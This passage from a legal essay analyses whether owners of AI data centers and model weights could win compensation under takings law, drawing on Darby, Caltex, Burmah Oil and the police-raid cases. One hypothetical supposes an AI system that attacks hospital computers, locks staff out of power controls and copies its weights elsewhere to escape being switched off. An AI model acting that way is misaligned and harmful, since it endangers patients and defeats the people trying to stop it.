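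A group of landlords won a ruling in May 2021 that the eviction moratorium exceeded the CDC's powers, but the judge suspended her ruling during the government's appeal. The moratorium had lasted 356 days when the Supreme Court lifted that suspension on August 26, calling the landlords "virtually certain" to succeed.

Other landlords had sued for compensation a month earlier. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case under the older rule, reasoning that an order beyond the CDC's powers could not be a taking. On appeal, the Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

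Judge Sharon Prost, writing for the majority, assumed that the CDC had exceeded its powers. She held that "authorized" means something different in takings law, where a court asks whether it can fairly charge the official's act to the government. Her test has two steps:

1. The official must have acted within the normal scope of the job, for example by carrying out an act of Congress in good faith.
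2. The act must not have contravened an explicit prohibition or some other clear expression of what Congress wanted.

Prost drew the test mainly from *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), in which officials refused a drilling permit, perhaps because they misread a statute. Interpreting that statute was part of their job, so the refusal could still be a taking. She distinguished *Hooe* and the case of the general because in both cases Congress had set a specific limit that the officials exceeded.

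The CDC passed both steps. Preventing the spread of disease between states is its job, the president had told it to consider halting evictions, and several judges had found its reading of the statute persuasive. Congress had not forbidden the ban and had extended it. Prost thought the government's position would absurdly let officials occupy private property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because they'd had no right to be there.

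The landlords also had to show that the moratorium was a physical taking, because they had given up any regulatory claim. Prost relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which held that making farms admit union organizers for a few hours was a taking, and could not see how making landlords house people who paid nothing was not one. The government cited a 1992 decision that upheld rent control for mobile-home parks, but the law in that case had let owners evict tenants who did not pay.

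### Dyk's dissent, and the case since

Judge Timothy Dyk thought the majority had confused two kinds of illegality. On his reading of the cases, an official who makes a factual mistake or violates some other statute may still be acting for the government, but an official who exceeds the statute that grants the power is not. He said that neither the Supreme Court nor his own court had ever found a taking when an official had exceeded that statute. He pointed out that these landlords had never asked for an injunction and had waited almost a year to sue. He took the nearly $50 billion in rent relief as a rough measure of what the ban cost, and feared that liability on that scale would lead agencies to abandon lawful programs too.

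Dyk is more persuasive on the Supreme Court's language, which refers repeatedly to authority from Congress and never to good faith, but Prost has a better answer to the practical problem. An injunction is an adequate remedy only if it arrives quickly, and the landlords who did everything Dyk recommended still waited almost a year.

The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case in June 2025 (*Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*). Judge Raymond Chen defended the ruling but called Dyk's reading reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. Three judges dissented. Dyk argued, among other points, that a federal appeals court in Virginia had already found the majority's reasoning contrary to traditional takings principles.

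The Supreme Court will not settle this question through *Darby* because the government decided not to seek review, according to the California Apartment Association's *Federal government declines Supreme Court review in Darby*. Government lawyers had twice obtained more time to seek it, the second time until November 3, 2025 (U.S. Supreme Court docket *No. 25A228*, 2025). The case returned to the Court of Federal Claims, and by May 2026 the next step was a trial or a settlement, Hoodline's *Dallas Landlord Leads Billion Dollar Showdown Over COVID Eviction Ban* (2026) reported. The appeals court had only allowed the claim to proceed, so the landlords still had no award almost five years after suing. Appeals courts also disagree on whether eviction bans are physical takings. The Supreme Court has declined to hear an appeal from landlords who lost on that question in the western states, as Jenner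 & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case* describes.

*Darby* matters to a data center operator because the Court of Federal Claims must follow it. If a president closed the site under section 606(c) of the Communications Act and a court later decided that "devices" in that section did not include servers, officials who had read the section in good faith would probably pass Prost's test. But the landlords' physical-taking argument would not help the operator, because an order to switch off machines lets nobody else onto the property. The operator would still have to overcome *Central Eureka*.

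Even the steel companies whose mills Truman seized might have lost a takings claim under *Darby*, because Congress had considered and rejected the power he used. In *Darby*, Judge Prost distinguished an earlier case partly because Congress had twice rejected the plan at issue there.

### The offshore wind orders

In January 2025 President Trump suspended new offshore wind leasing and ordered a review of existing leases. In April the interior secretary halted Empire Wind, a project off New York, saying the previous administration had rushed its approval. He lifted the order after about a month of negotiations, without a court ruling.

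A judge did review the order to Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the agency that leases the seabed, stopped work on August 22, when offshore construction was about 80 percent complete and the developer had spent or committed about $5 billion. The bureau cited national security and interference with other uses of the sea, although the Defense Department had found no conflict with military operations during the project's review. The developer sued on September 4 and won a preliminary injunction on September 22, a month after the order.

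On December 22 the government issued new 90-day suspensions for Revolution Wind and four other projects. This time it cited classified Defense Department reports and turbines' interference with radar. All five developers won injunctions. The first came after 21 days, again for Revolution Wind, and the last after 42, for Sunrise Wind. Construction resumed, and Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, finished building in March 2026.

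These judges acted quickly by the standards of federal litigation, even though the government had invoked national security. An AI developer might not get the same treatment, because the wind developers could cite years of federal reviews that had approved the projects the government was stopping. Few data centers, and probably no AI models, have a comparable record.

### Buyouts and the Judgment Fund

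In March 2026 the government also agreed to pay the French energy company TotalEnergies about $928 million to give up its offshore wind leases, roughly what the company had bid for them in 2022. TotalEnergies was not developing any of the five halted projects.

The money for such buyouts comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that Congress created in 1956 to pay court judgments against the United States. It also covers settlements that the Justice Department makes in actual or imminent lawsuits, if no other appropriation is available. Once the government's lawyers certify a payment, the Treasury makes it without a new vote in Congress. The agency that caused the loss usually does not have to repay the fund, although it does for most contract disputes. The fund would also pay an award of just compensation for a data center.

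Opponents have challenged the use of the fund for the wind buyouts. The government's case is weakest on the requirement of a real dispute. If nobody was about to sue, the payment was a purchase rather than a settlement, and purchases need money that Congress has appropriated for them. TotalEnergies did have a plausible claim. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to return $156 million to two oil companies after a new statute broke the terms of their leases off North Carolina. But a plausible claim doesn't show that TotalEnergies was likely to sue, and the government has an incentive to conclude that it was.

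The oil companies won on their contracts with the government, without having to prove a taking. Most data center operators have no such contract. Those that lease federal land might, and the Energy Department has been offering sites to AI companies.

### Can a stop order be a taking?

Warren and Harralson (2026), in *Taking It Personally*, argue that presidential stop orders can be takings, using Revolution Wind as their example. They apply the *Penn Central* factors and find that each favors the developer. Cancellation could cost it more than $6 billion, it had invested in reliance on approvals that spanned three administrations, and the order applied to a single project. They distinguish *Tahoe-Sierra* because the building bans in that case covered a whole area and served a defined planning process, while the August order against Revolution Wind had no end date.

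That argument is much stronger for a project the government cancels than for one it delays by a month. The $6 billion is the loss from a permanent cancellation, but the developer resumed work after 31 days, so a court would measure the loss from the delay.

Warren and Harralson also think the order had no basis in the offshore leasing statute, which lets a president withdraw only areas that the government has not yet leased. They think officials' statements cast doubt on the security rationale, since the interior secretary had mentioned electricity prices and whales as well as radar. They propose that courts look for a "spite taking" by examining officials' past statements, sudden departures from normal procedure and unequal treatment of similar owners. If all three point to spite, the court would presume that the order serves no public use, and the government would need substantial evidence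 to rebut that presumption.

An owner who proved a spite taking would get the order struck down, as an injunction already does, because the takings clause does not allow a taking for private ends even with payment. The proof could also hurt an owner who wanted money. Prost's test depends heavily on good faith, so evidence that officials acted from malice would make their order less likely to count as the government's act. In *Sun Oil Co. v. United States* (1978), the Court of Claims held that the interior secretary had no authority under the same statute to take an oil company's lease rights outside a war or national emergency, so the company had no takings claim. The *Darby* majority left that result undisturbed.

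### The tariff ruling

A president who wanted to act against an AI system might use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can use the act to block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on most imports, but the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) that the act's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax.

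The ruling leaves the power to prohibit largely intact. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that a president could now ban imports entirely but not charge a dollar on them. The act could therefore still support an order that stops a company from serving foreign customers or freezes a foreign-owned data center, but a tax or fee on computing imposed under the same language would almost certainly fail.

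Other limits in IEEPA matter more for a shutdown. The act requires a foreign interest in the property, and there may be none when an American company runs its own model for American customers. It also exempts information and informational materials, which is one reason courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A president who used it to close a purely domestic site would be making the kind of stretch the Court has just rejected. Outside armed conflict, the act lets the government freeze property but not take ownership of it, so it would be a poor basis for taking a company's chips.

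An importer who paid an unlawful tariff can claim a refund because the Treasury has the money, and courts allow such claims even when the official had no authority to collect the tariff. An operator whose data center was shut down has no refund to claim, because it paid the Treasury nothing.

### What the example facility could get back, and when

The operator of the 100-megawatt site loses $3 million each day the machines are off. The table applies that figure to the time other owners waited before a court order actually lifted the government's restrictions on them.

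| Order | Days until relief | Loss to the example facility over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Five wind farms, December 2025 | 21 to 42 | $63–126 million |
| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | 31 | $93 million |
| Steel mills, 1952 | 55 | $165 million |
| Eviction moratorium, 2020–21 | 356 | $1.07 billion |

An injunction would come first, and the operator could shorten the wait by suing immediately. Revolution Wind took 13 days to file, a delay that would have cost the example facility $39 million. The bigger risk is that a higher court suspends the injunction, as in the steel companies' case, or that the judge does, as in the landlords' case.

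The injunction would not return the money already lost. The operator probably would not receive compensation for a month-long order that only switched the machines off either, so it would bear the loss even though the order was illegal.

If officials had instead seized the site and run it, the operator could use *Darby* to claim a month's rent, with interest. That would nearly cover its losses, though the landlords' experience suggests a wait of five years or more. The stronger claim to money could also make an injunction harder to get, because judges normally reserve injunctions for harm that money cannot repair later. The government made that argument about the steel mills and lost, partly because compensation was doubtful, but *Darby* has made it less doubtful.

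The operator cannot pursue both remedies at once, because a federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit over the same facts is pending in another court. In practice the operator would finish the injunction case first and then sue for compensation within the six years the law allows.

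## Oil installations destroyed in 1941 and 1942, and the necessity defense

An injunction can make officials switch machines back on, but if they have destroyed the machines, the operator can only sue for money. The government will usually answer with the necessity defense, the rule that it need not pay for property it destroys to avert an imminent public disaster. After the Second World War, American and British courts reached opposite conclusions on that defense in two cases with almost the same facts. Within ten weeks of each other, American and British forces had blown up oil installations so that the advancing Japanese could not use them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the American government owed nothing. Britain's highest court held that the British government did owe compensation, but Parliament then cancelled the debt.

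### The Manila terminals

When Japan attacked the Philippines in December 1941, three companies (Caltex, Shell and Standard-Vacuum) owned terminals in the Pandacan district of Manila, where they stored fuel from incoming ships. The U.S. Army stationed an officer there to control distribution and requisitioned much of the fuel. On December 25, as American troops withdrew, the Army's chief engineer told the companies by letter that the Army had requisitioned the terminals and would handle any destruction. Engineers blew up the terminals on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering the city.

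The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The Court of Claims ordered it to pay for those too. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *United States v. Caltex, Inc.* (1952).

The companies had a good formal argument, because the army had requisitioned the terminals in writing, controlled them and planned their destruction carefully while it still held the city. Chief Justice Fred Vinson thought none of this mattered, because the army's only purpose was to stop the enemy from using the terminals. In the older cases where the Court had made the government pay, such as one about steamboats in the Civil War, the army had wanted to use the property itself. Vinson added that the companies would clearly have had no claim if the army had retreated first and destroyed the terminals afterwards,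 and he saw no reason to make the government pay because the army had acted sooner.

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Hugo Black. He thought the army had appropriated the terminals for the war effort as clearly as if it had requisitioned food, so the public should bear the loss. He also noted that the terminals were not a nuisance, since they were dangerous only because the enemy was about to capture them.

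Later courts have extended *Caltex*. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2004), the owners of a factory in Sudan sought $50 million after American missiles destroyed it in 1998. President Clinton had said the factory was linked to chemical weapons, which the owners denied. The Federal Circuit held that judges cannot review a president's decision to treat property abroad as an enemy target, so it did not consider necessity. The owner of a foreign data center that the United States bombed would face the same barrier.

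### The Burmese oil installations

On February 3, 1942, the British government ordered the destruction of the oil companies' installations in Burma (now Myanmar), then a British colony. An expert it sent supervised the work over the following weeks. Troops blew up the installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese occupied the city.

After the war Britain gave businesses with losses in Burma about £10 million to rebuild, and the Burmah Oil Company received about £4¾ million of it. The government called this rehabilitation rather than compensation and told the companies to expect no more. The companies sued in Burma and lost in 1960, so they sued the British government in Scotland.

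In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the company by three votes to two. Britain has no equivalent of the takings clause, so the company relied on judge-made law about the royal prerogative, the powers the government holds without a statute. The majority held that the government must pay for property it destroys under the prerogative, unless the loss is battle damage.

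Lord Reid defined battle damage broadly to include accidents in the course of fighting and deliberate destruction, such as blowing up a bridge before the enemy captures it. He thought it would be absurd for compensation to depend on how near the enemy was. But he took from the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel a distinction between harm caused by "inevitable necessity" and harm that a government causes deliberately as a precaution, and the oil demolitions were a precaution. The American companies had pointed to the same kind of planning, but Vinson had considered it irrelevant.

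Lord Upjohn doubted that the old emergency rules still fitted modern life. A man who pulled down his neighbor's house to stop a fire, he said, "would be told that he ought to have dialled 999". The privilege to destroy property in an emergency suited a time when no public service would come. Now that public services respond to emergencies, it is less clear why an owner should go without payment when the service itself damages the property.

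### Parliament cancels the debt

The government had warned the companies in writing that it would change the law if they won, and the War Damage Bill did so. Treasury minister Niall MacDermot defended the bill in Parliament (UK Parliament, *War Damage Bill*). He put all twelve pending claims at about £84 million with simple interest, or nearly £160 million with compound interest. Burmah Oil's group was claiming more than £31 million before interest, although another member said the company meant to pursue no more than £30 million. The Lords had decided only a preliminary point of law, so no court had found that any particular sum was due.

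MacDermot argued that the majority's distinction was indefensible. Under it, a commander who destroys a factory to block enemy tanks would owe nothing, while one who destroys it to keep its products from the enemy would owe its full value. If the second commander instead mined the factory and waited for the enemy to occupy it, he would probably owe nothing. MacDermot also thought it wrong to pay oil shareholders in full when war widows had to live on modest pensions.

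The War Damage Act became law on June 2, 1965. It abolished any common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully destroys during a war or in anticipation of one, and it applied to the pending cases.

Parliament could do this because the right to payment came from the common law, which any statute can override. Congress cannot override an award that the Fifth Amendment requires. An American owner who establishes a taking is therefore more secure than Burmah Oil was, but *Caltex* makes a taking harder to establish.

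### Fires, bridges and cedar trees

Vinson relied on a remark in *United States v. Pacific Railroad* (1887). During the Civil War, Union officers had destroyed bridges belonging to a Missouri railroad to slow a Confederate advance, and the army later rebuilt bridges on the line. The Supreme Court refused to let the government subtract the rebuilding costs from money it owed the railroad. It also said that the government had no duty to pay for what it had destroyed out of military necessity. The railroad had not asked for that money, so the remark was arguably unnecessary to the decision. In *Caltex* the Court declined to settle that question and adopted the remark as law.

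The peacetime rule comes from cases about fires. *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879) arose from the great Boston fire of 1872, when firefighters destroyed a building to stop the flames from spreading. A Massachusetts statute compensated owners if the proper fire officers ordered a demolition, but the claimant could not show such an order. That left him with the common law, under which anyone could destroy property in "actual necessity" to stop a fire without owing the owner compensation. The decision concerned state law, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in *Vicki Baker v. City of McKinney, Texas* (2024), but later courts have relied on it in takings cases.

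In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia order to cut down diseased cedars to protect apple orchards. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to the red cedars it lives on but ruins nearby apple trees. Apples were a major crop in Virginia, so the state let its entomologist order owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. One owner received $100 toward the cost of cutting and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the lost value of his standing trees or his land. The Court reasoned that the state had to choose between the cedars and the apple trees, since doing nothing would have let the apple trees be destroyed. It did not require proof that the cedars were a nuisance under common law.

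The defense applies even when the property loses all its value. In *Lucas*, the beachfront case that established the total-loss rule, the Court said in a footnote that a state could still rely on *Bowditch* to avoid paying for property destroyed to stop a fire or a similarly grave threat.

### What the government has to show

A government that claims necessity must show that the danger was real and imminent and that the measure was reasonably needed to meet it. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), which concerned a trader's goods that an army officer had seized in the Mexican War, the Supreme Court required an immediate danger or a need too urgent to wait. It also said that courts should judge the officer on the facts as they appeared at the time.

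Courts also consider whether the property was the source of the danger. The defense does not strictly require this, since the Boston building had not started the fire. But it greatly strengthens the government's position, because an owner whose property is causing the harm has less reason to say that the public singled it out.

*TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013) shows that an official emergency is not enough to establish the necessity defense. During California wildfires in 2008, the U.S. Forest Service deliberately burned timber on a company's land to deprive the main fire of fuel. The company said it lost about 1,800 acres of timber worth $6.6 million. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit, treating firefighting as necessity almost by definition. The Federal Circuit reversed because the government had to prove actual necessity, and the court could not decide from the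 complaint alone how close the danger was or whether firefighters needed to burn this particular land.

The source of the danger helps explain two Federal Circuit decisions about poultry, although both were regulatory cases under the *Penn Central* test. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the government quarantined part of Virginia to contain avian influenza. The Yanceys' breeding turkeys were healthy, but the family could no longer sell the eggs across state lines and had to sell the flock for slaughter, losing 77 percent of its value. The court awarded compensation. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), by contrast, investigators had traced salmonella outbreaks to three of an egg producer's farms. The government stopped the farms from selling fresh eggs for about two years, though they could still sell eggs for pasteurizing at a lower price. The Court of Federal Claims awarded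 more than $5 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed because the loss was only about a tenth of the eggs' value and the government was protecting human health.

If officials close a data center because it might be running the same dangerous software as a neighbor, its owner is in roughly the Yanceys' position, but if they have found the software there, the owner's position is closer to Rose Acre's.

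### A house in Texas

On July 25, 2020, an armed fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He let the girl go but told the police that he planned to shoot it out with them. They fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors with explosives and drove an armored vehicle through the fence. When they got in, they found that he had killed himself. The damage came to about $50,000, and Baker's insurer refused to pay because the police had caused it.

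A jury awarded her nearly $60,000. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed. The court rejected the city's proposed rule that damage under the police power is never a taking. But it held that a city owes nothing under the takings clause if an emergency was still under way and its officers, judged objectively, needed to damage the property to protect people from immediate danger.

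Baker lost under that rule because she had agreed that the police acted properly. Yet her daughter had given the police a key, a garage opener and the gate code before the assault, according to *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. This does not prove that gentler means would have worked against an armed man in an attic, but the courts never had to decide the question.

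The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately that the question was serious and still open. She thought the Court's precedents might support an exception when the property's destruction is "inevitable", as with the building in *Bowditch* or the terminals in *Caltex*, but she wrote that the destruction of Baker's house was "necessary, but not inevitable".

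The distinction also bears on how much an owner has lost. A building in the path of a fire is worth little whether or not firefighters destroy it, so its owner might receive very little even under a rule requiring payment at market value. MacDermot made a related point about Burma, where records suggested that the Japanese had repaired some of the installations and then destroyed them again as they retreated. By contrast, Baker's house would have survived if a fugitive had not chosen it and the police had not followed him.

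She eventually won under the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use. In *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), the state's Supreme Court had allowed a similar claim over a house that burned while police were recapturing three escaped convicts. The court said the police had done nothing wrong but the innocent owners were still entitled to payment. It kept a defense for "great public necessity", but gave war, riot and pestilence as examples. In *Vicki Baker v. City of McKinney, Texas* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that *Steele* controlled and upheld the award of $59,656.59, almost six years after the raid. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

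### The police-raid cases since

Other federal courts have been less favorable to owners than the Fifth Circuit was in 2023. In October 2025 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled against Amy Hadley. Police in South Bend, Indiana, had filled her house with tear gas after tracing a fugitive there through an internet address, though he had never been inside. The court held that the takings clause does not cover damage from police "executing a lawful search warrant". As Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property* (2026) points out, this rule is categorical, so courts applying it do not consider necessity.

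In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against Carlos Pena, whose print shop police had wrecked during a 13-hour standoff. The court's exception covers officers who destroy property "while acting reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety". Pena, like Baker, had accepted that the officers acted reasonably, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Court Of Appeals Carves Out Necessity Exception*. So neither the Fifth nor the Ninth Circuit has yet had to decide what the government owes an owner who proves that less destructive means would have worked.

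State courts have been more willing to make governments pay. The law blog page *SWAT takings* reports that on September 9, 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court held that damaging property in a valid exercise of the police power did not make the state categorically immune.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either Hadley's or Pena's case on October 19, 2026, Buehler reported in *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* (2026). The same day, Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote about the issue again in a case about Chicago's practice of seizing cars over unpaid parking tickets. They urged lower courts to define any police-power exemption "carefully and narrowly" and to explain where it comes from, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*. The Court's practice requires four votes to take a case, so two justices cannot do so alone.

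### Who should pay for a rescue

Owners usually begin with the Supreme Court's 1960 statement that the takings clause stops the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should carry. Catching a dangerous fugitive benefits a whole town, and it is hard to see why the owner of the house he picked should pay for the damage. Pena's lawyers, quoted in Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026), add that the clause already assumes the government is acting for a good reason. If good reasons excused payment, the clause would apply only to bad government acts, which courts can forbid outright.

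Thomas, in *Evaluating Emergency Takings* (2021), finds the same idea in an English case of 1606. The king's agents could dig for saltpeter, an ingredient of gunpowder, on private land without the owner's consent, but they had to leave the land as they had found it. Thomas would let the government avoid paying only if it shows that its measure was actually needed to prevent an imminent danger posed by the owner's own use of the property, and went no further than necessary. Under this test, which is stricter than current law, the government would have had to pay in *Bowditch*, because the building's owner had not caused the fire.

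The owners' case is stronger because home insurance policies normally exclude damage that public authorities cause. Owners therefore often cannot insure against the loss, but the public can share it through taxes.

Governments object that a duty to compensate would make officials hesitate in an emergency, when a few minutes' delay could be fatal. MacDermot undercut this objection when he defended a retroactive law in the Commons. He said that neither the companies nor the commander in Burma had given any thought to compensation, because in such a situation "no one directs his mind to these questions". If he was right, a duty to pay would not have slowed the demolition. Federal officials in the United States have even less reason to hesitate over compensation, since the Judgment Fund would normally pay the award. Whether officers fear being sued personally is a separate question.

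The government has better arguments about scale and about where to draw the line. The Ninth Circuit worried that Pena's theory would turn every stray police bullet, and every car an ambulance scrapes, into a constitutional claim. Courts can partly answer that concern by requiring compensation only for intended damage. The Fourth Circuit, for example, rejected a South Carolina beekeeper's claim after a county's mosquito spraying accidentally killed her bees, even though it held that uses of the police power are not automatically exempt from the Takings Clause. MacDermot's point about war is harder to answer. When a whole country has suffered, paying a few owners in full can be unfair to everyone else. That is a reason not to pay for every loss in a general catastrophe, but it is a weak reason not to pay when officials destroy one building to protect an otherwise unharmed city.

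An AI data center also differs from a house. Baker could not have stopped a fugitive, even one who had once worked there as a handyman, from choosing her attic, but an operator can check who its customers are, monitor its machines and install a reliable way to cut them off. Paying all operators in full would weaken their reason to take these precautions, but paying none would give officials no financial reason to choose the gentler measure.

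### Chips destroyed when a switch would have worked

Suppose a customer at the example facility is running an AI system that has started breaking into hospital computers and that the customer cannot stop. The operator has followed every rule and received no warning. Officials could cut the site's power or its network connection, but they instead destroy all 50,000 chips, worth $3 billion.

The danger is real and imminent if the attacks are still going on. A real and imminent danger is much harder to prove if officials acted on a forecast that the system might become dangerous. Officials might also target the wrong building, as the police did with Hadley. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, so an internet address is weak evidence of where a system is running.

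Officials would have the most trouble showing that destroying the chips was necessary. Keeping the site off costs the operator $3 million a day, so destroying the chips costs it as much as 1,000 days of disconnection. The government would have to explain why disconnection looked inadequate at the time. One explanation might be that the system had locked the staff out of the power controls and the backup generators were running. If the system had already copied its weights to another site, destroying these chips would not have ended the danger, and the government's case would be even weaker.

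The dangerous system was running on chips that were not themselves a hazard, much as the fungus lived on the Virginia cedars, so *Miller* helps the government to some extent. But Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apple trees, while officials here could have stopped the attacks and left the chips intact.

The operator should not concede, as Baker and Pena did, that the destruction was necessary. If the operator disputes necessity, the government might answer that needless destruction was unauthorized and so not a taking. Under *Darby*, the eviction-moratorium case, that answer would probably fail against a federal claim if the agents were doing their normal job in good faith and Congress had not forbidden what they did.

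The outcome would still depend on who destroyed the chips and where.

| Who destroyed the chips | Rule that applies | Operator's prospects if disconnection would have sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agents, anywhere in the US | Federal Circuit precedents conflict | Uncertain |
| Local police in Texas, federal claim | No payment if objectively necessary to protect people | Good |
| Local police in Texas, state claim | Payment to innocent owners, except in a great public calamity | Very good |
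| Local police in Indiana, federal claim | No payment for damage under a lawful search warrant | Poor |
| Local police in California, federal claim | No payment if police acted reasonably in necessary defense of public safety | Depends on whether the mistake was reasonable |

In the first row, *TrinCo* conflicts with *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), in which the government seized an innocent wholesaler's drugs as evidence against someone else and kept them until they expired. The Federal Circuit held that this was an exercise of the police power, not a taking. Government lawyers would argue that agents stopping a computer crime are in the same position. The operator would argue that destroying $3 billion of chips to end an emergency is closer to burning a forest, as in *TrinCo*, and that the government must therefore prove actual necessity.

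If the operator won, a court might not award the full $3 billion. An emergency that justified disconnecting the data center for 30 days would also have justified the resulting $90 million loss without payment. A court that limited the defense to necessary losses could leave that $90 million with the operator and make the government pay the remaining $2.91 billion. None of the rulings above requires that split, but it would give officials a reason to disconnect first.

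In Texas, the city would argue that an out-of-control AI system is a great public calamity, like a war or an epidemic. That argument would be hard to sustain for attacks that a technician could have ended by cutting a cable. It would be much stronger if the system had already shut down the state's electricity grid and officials had tried and failed to disconnect the system.

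## Seizing, copying or deleting model weights

Officials who want to stop an AI system permanently might target its model weights instead of the building or the chips. A large model's weights take up perhaps a few terabytes, so an agent could carry them away on one portable drive. The developer may still have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the computing that produced them.

Property law developed around things that only one person can hold at a time, so it is hard to apply to model weights. If an official copies a model, the developer still has it and can keep selling access, but loses exclusivity. Most of a leading model's value comes from that exclusivity, because customers pay more for a model they cannot get elsewhere. If rivals could run the same weights, competition would push the price down toward the cost of computing.

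The government could take the only copy of the weights, copy them and leave the original, order the developer to keep them but not use them, or have them deleted. US law treats these acts differently. The official's reason matters almost as much as the act itself, because courts rarely award anything for property that the government holds as evidence of a crime.

### Weights as trade secrets

Trade-secret law is a safer basis for a claim than copyright. Copyright protects the work of human authors, and a training algorithm sets the numbers in a model, so a court might not find copyright in weights. If it did, a federal statute would let the developer sue the government for infringement without proving a taking.

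In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court established that the takings clause protects trade secrets, meaning information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not know it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and it had to give the data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell the pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' applications. The Court held that the data was property to the extent that it was a trade secret under Missouri law.

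In *Monsanto*, the Court thought it irrelevant that the company could keep using its data, because a secret's value lies in having it alone and disclosure destroys that value. The same reasoning would weaken the argument a government would make after copying a model, that the developer still has it.

By the same reasoning, some developers have no claim. An owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property right, so a government that copies an openly published model takes no property. That is probably also true of stolen weights once the thieves have put them online.

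The First Amendment is unlikely to give the developer a better claim. Mark and Scher (2025) think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model as speech, but not the weights. Their paper, *Governing AI R&D*, surveys the legal risks of AI regulation under free-speech law, administrative law and due process, but not under the takings clause.

### Taking the only copy

If agents take the only copy of the weights for the government's own use, the developer can rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 U.S. Supreme Court decision. A federal program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. The government exported those raisins or gave them away to keep the market orderly. When the Horne family refused to let the government's trucks in to collect their share, the government fined them about $480,000,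 the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

Eight justices agreed that the program was a physical taking. They held that the government has the same duty to pay when it takes a car as when it takes a home. That rule would also cover a drive containing model weights.

The Court accepted that a limit on raisin production might cost growers just as much without being a physical taking, but said that under the Constitution the means matter as well as the ends. This responds in a way to Justice Harlan's complaint about the gold mines, though the Court restates the distinction more than it defends it.

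*Horne* may also help a developer avoid the usual rule that an owner must comply first and sue for money later. The Court let the Hornes raise the taking as a defense to the fine. A developer that refused to hand over its weights could try the same defense, although the Hornes' position under the raisin program was unusual.

### Making a copy

The D.C. Circuit's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023) is the most useful precedent for a developer that must supply a copy of its weights. Federal law requires the copyright owner of a published work to deposit two copies for the Library of Congress. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of 341 titles, later reduced to 240, from a small print-on-demand press run by its founder and his husband from their home in Virginia. If they refused, they faced a fine of up to $250 per title plus the retail price of the copies, and a further $2,500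 if the refusal was willful.

The court held that this was a physical taking. The government called the deposit a fair exchange for copyright protection, but authors get copyright automatically and keep it whether or not they deposit anything, so the press received nothing in return.

The ruling covers only printed books. The Copyright Office offered during the lawsuit to accept electronic files, but the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether demanding those would also be a taking, because neither side had asked it to. The trial judge had thought it "not at all clear" how rules developed for land would apply to digital copies. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) said that it would not seek Supreme Court review and that the Copyright Office intended to let publishers deposit electronic files.

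A press that hands over a printed book loses that book, but a developer that hands over a copy of its model weights loses only the drive, which is worth a few hundred dollars. To recover more, the developer has to show that the government took its trade secret. That brings the dispute back to *Monsanto*, where the Court did not use the physical-taking rule and asked mainly what the company could reasonably have expected, which depended on when it had submitted each piece of data.

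| Date of submission | Legal position then | Is disclosure a taking? | Comparable AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Pesticide law made no promise about safety data | No | Lets officials examine its weights without a promise of secrecy |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Explicit protection for trade secrets | Yes, unless the competitor's payment covers the loss | Shares weights under a law that promises secrecy |
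| After September 30, 1978 | Disclosure and use allowed on stated terms | No | Accepts a license whose terms let the government use the weights |

A developer that has submitted nothing to the government and then receives an order to allow copying does not fit any of these rows. It never gave up secrecy in exchange for a benefit, so it has a better claim than Monsanto had for most of its data.

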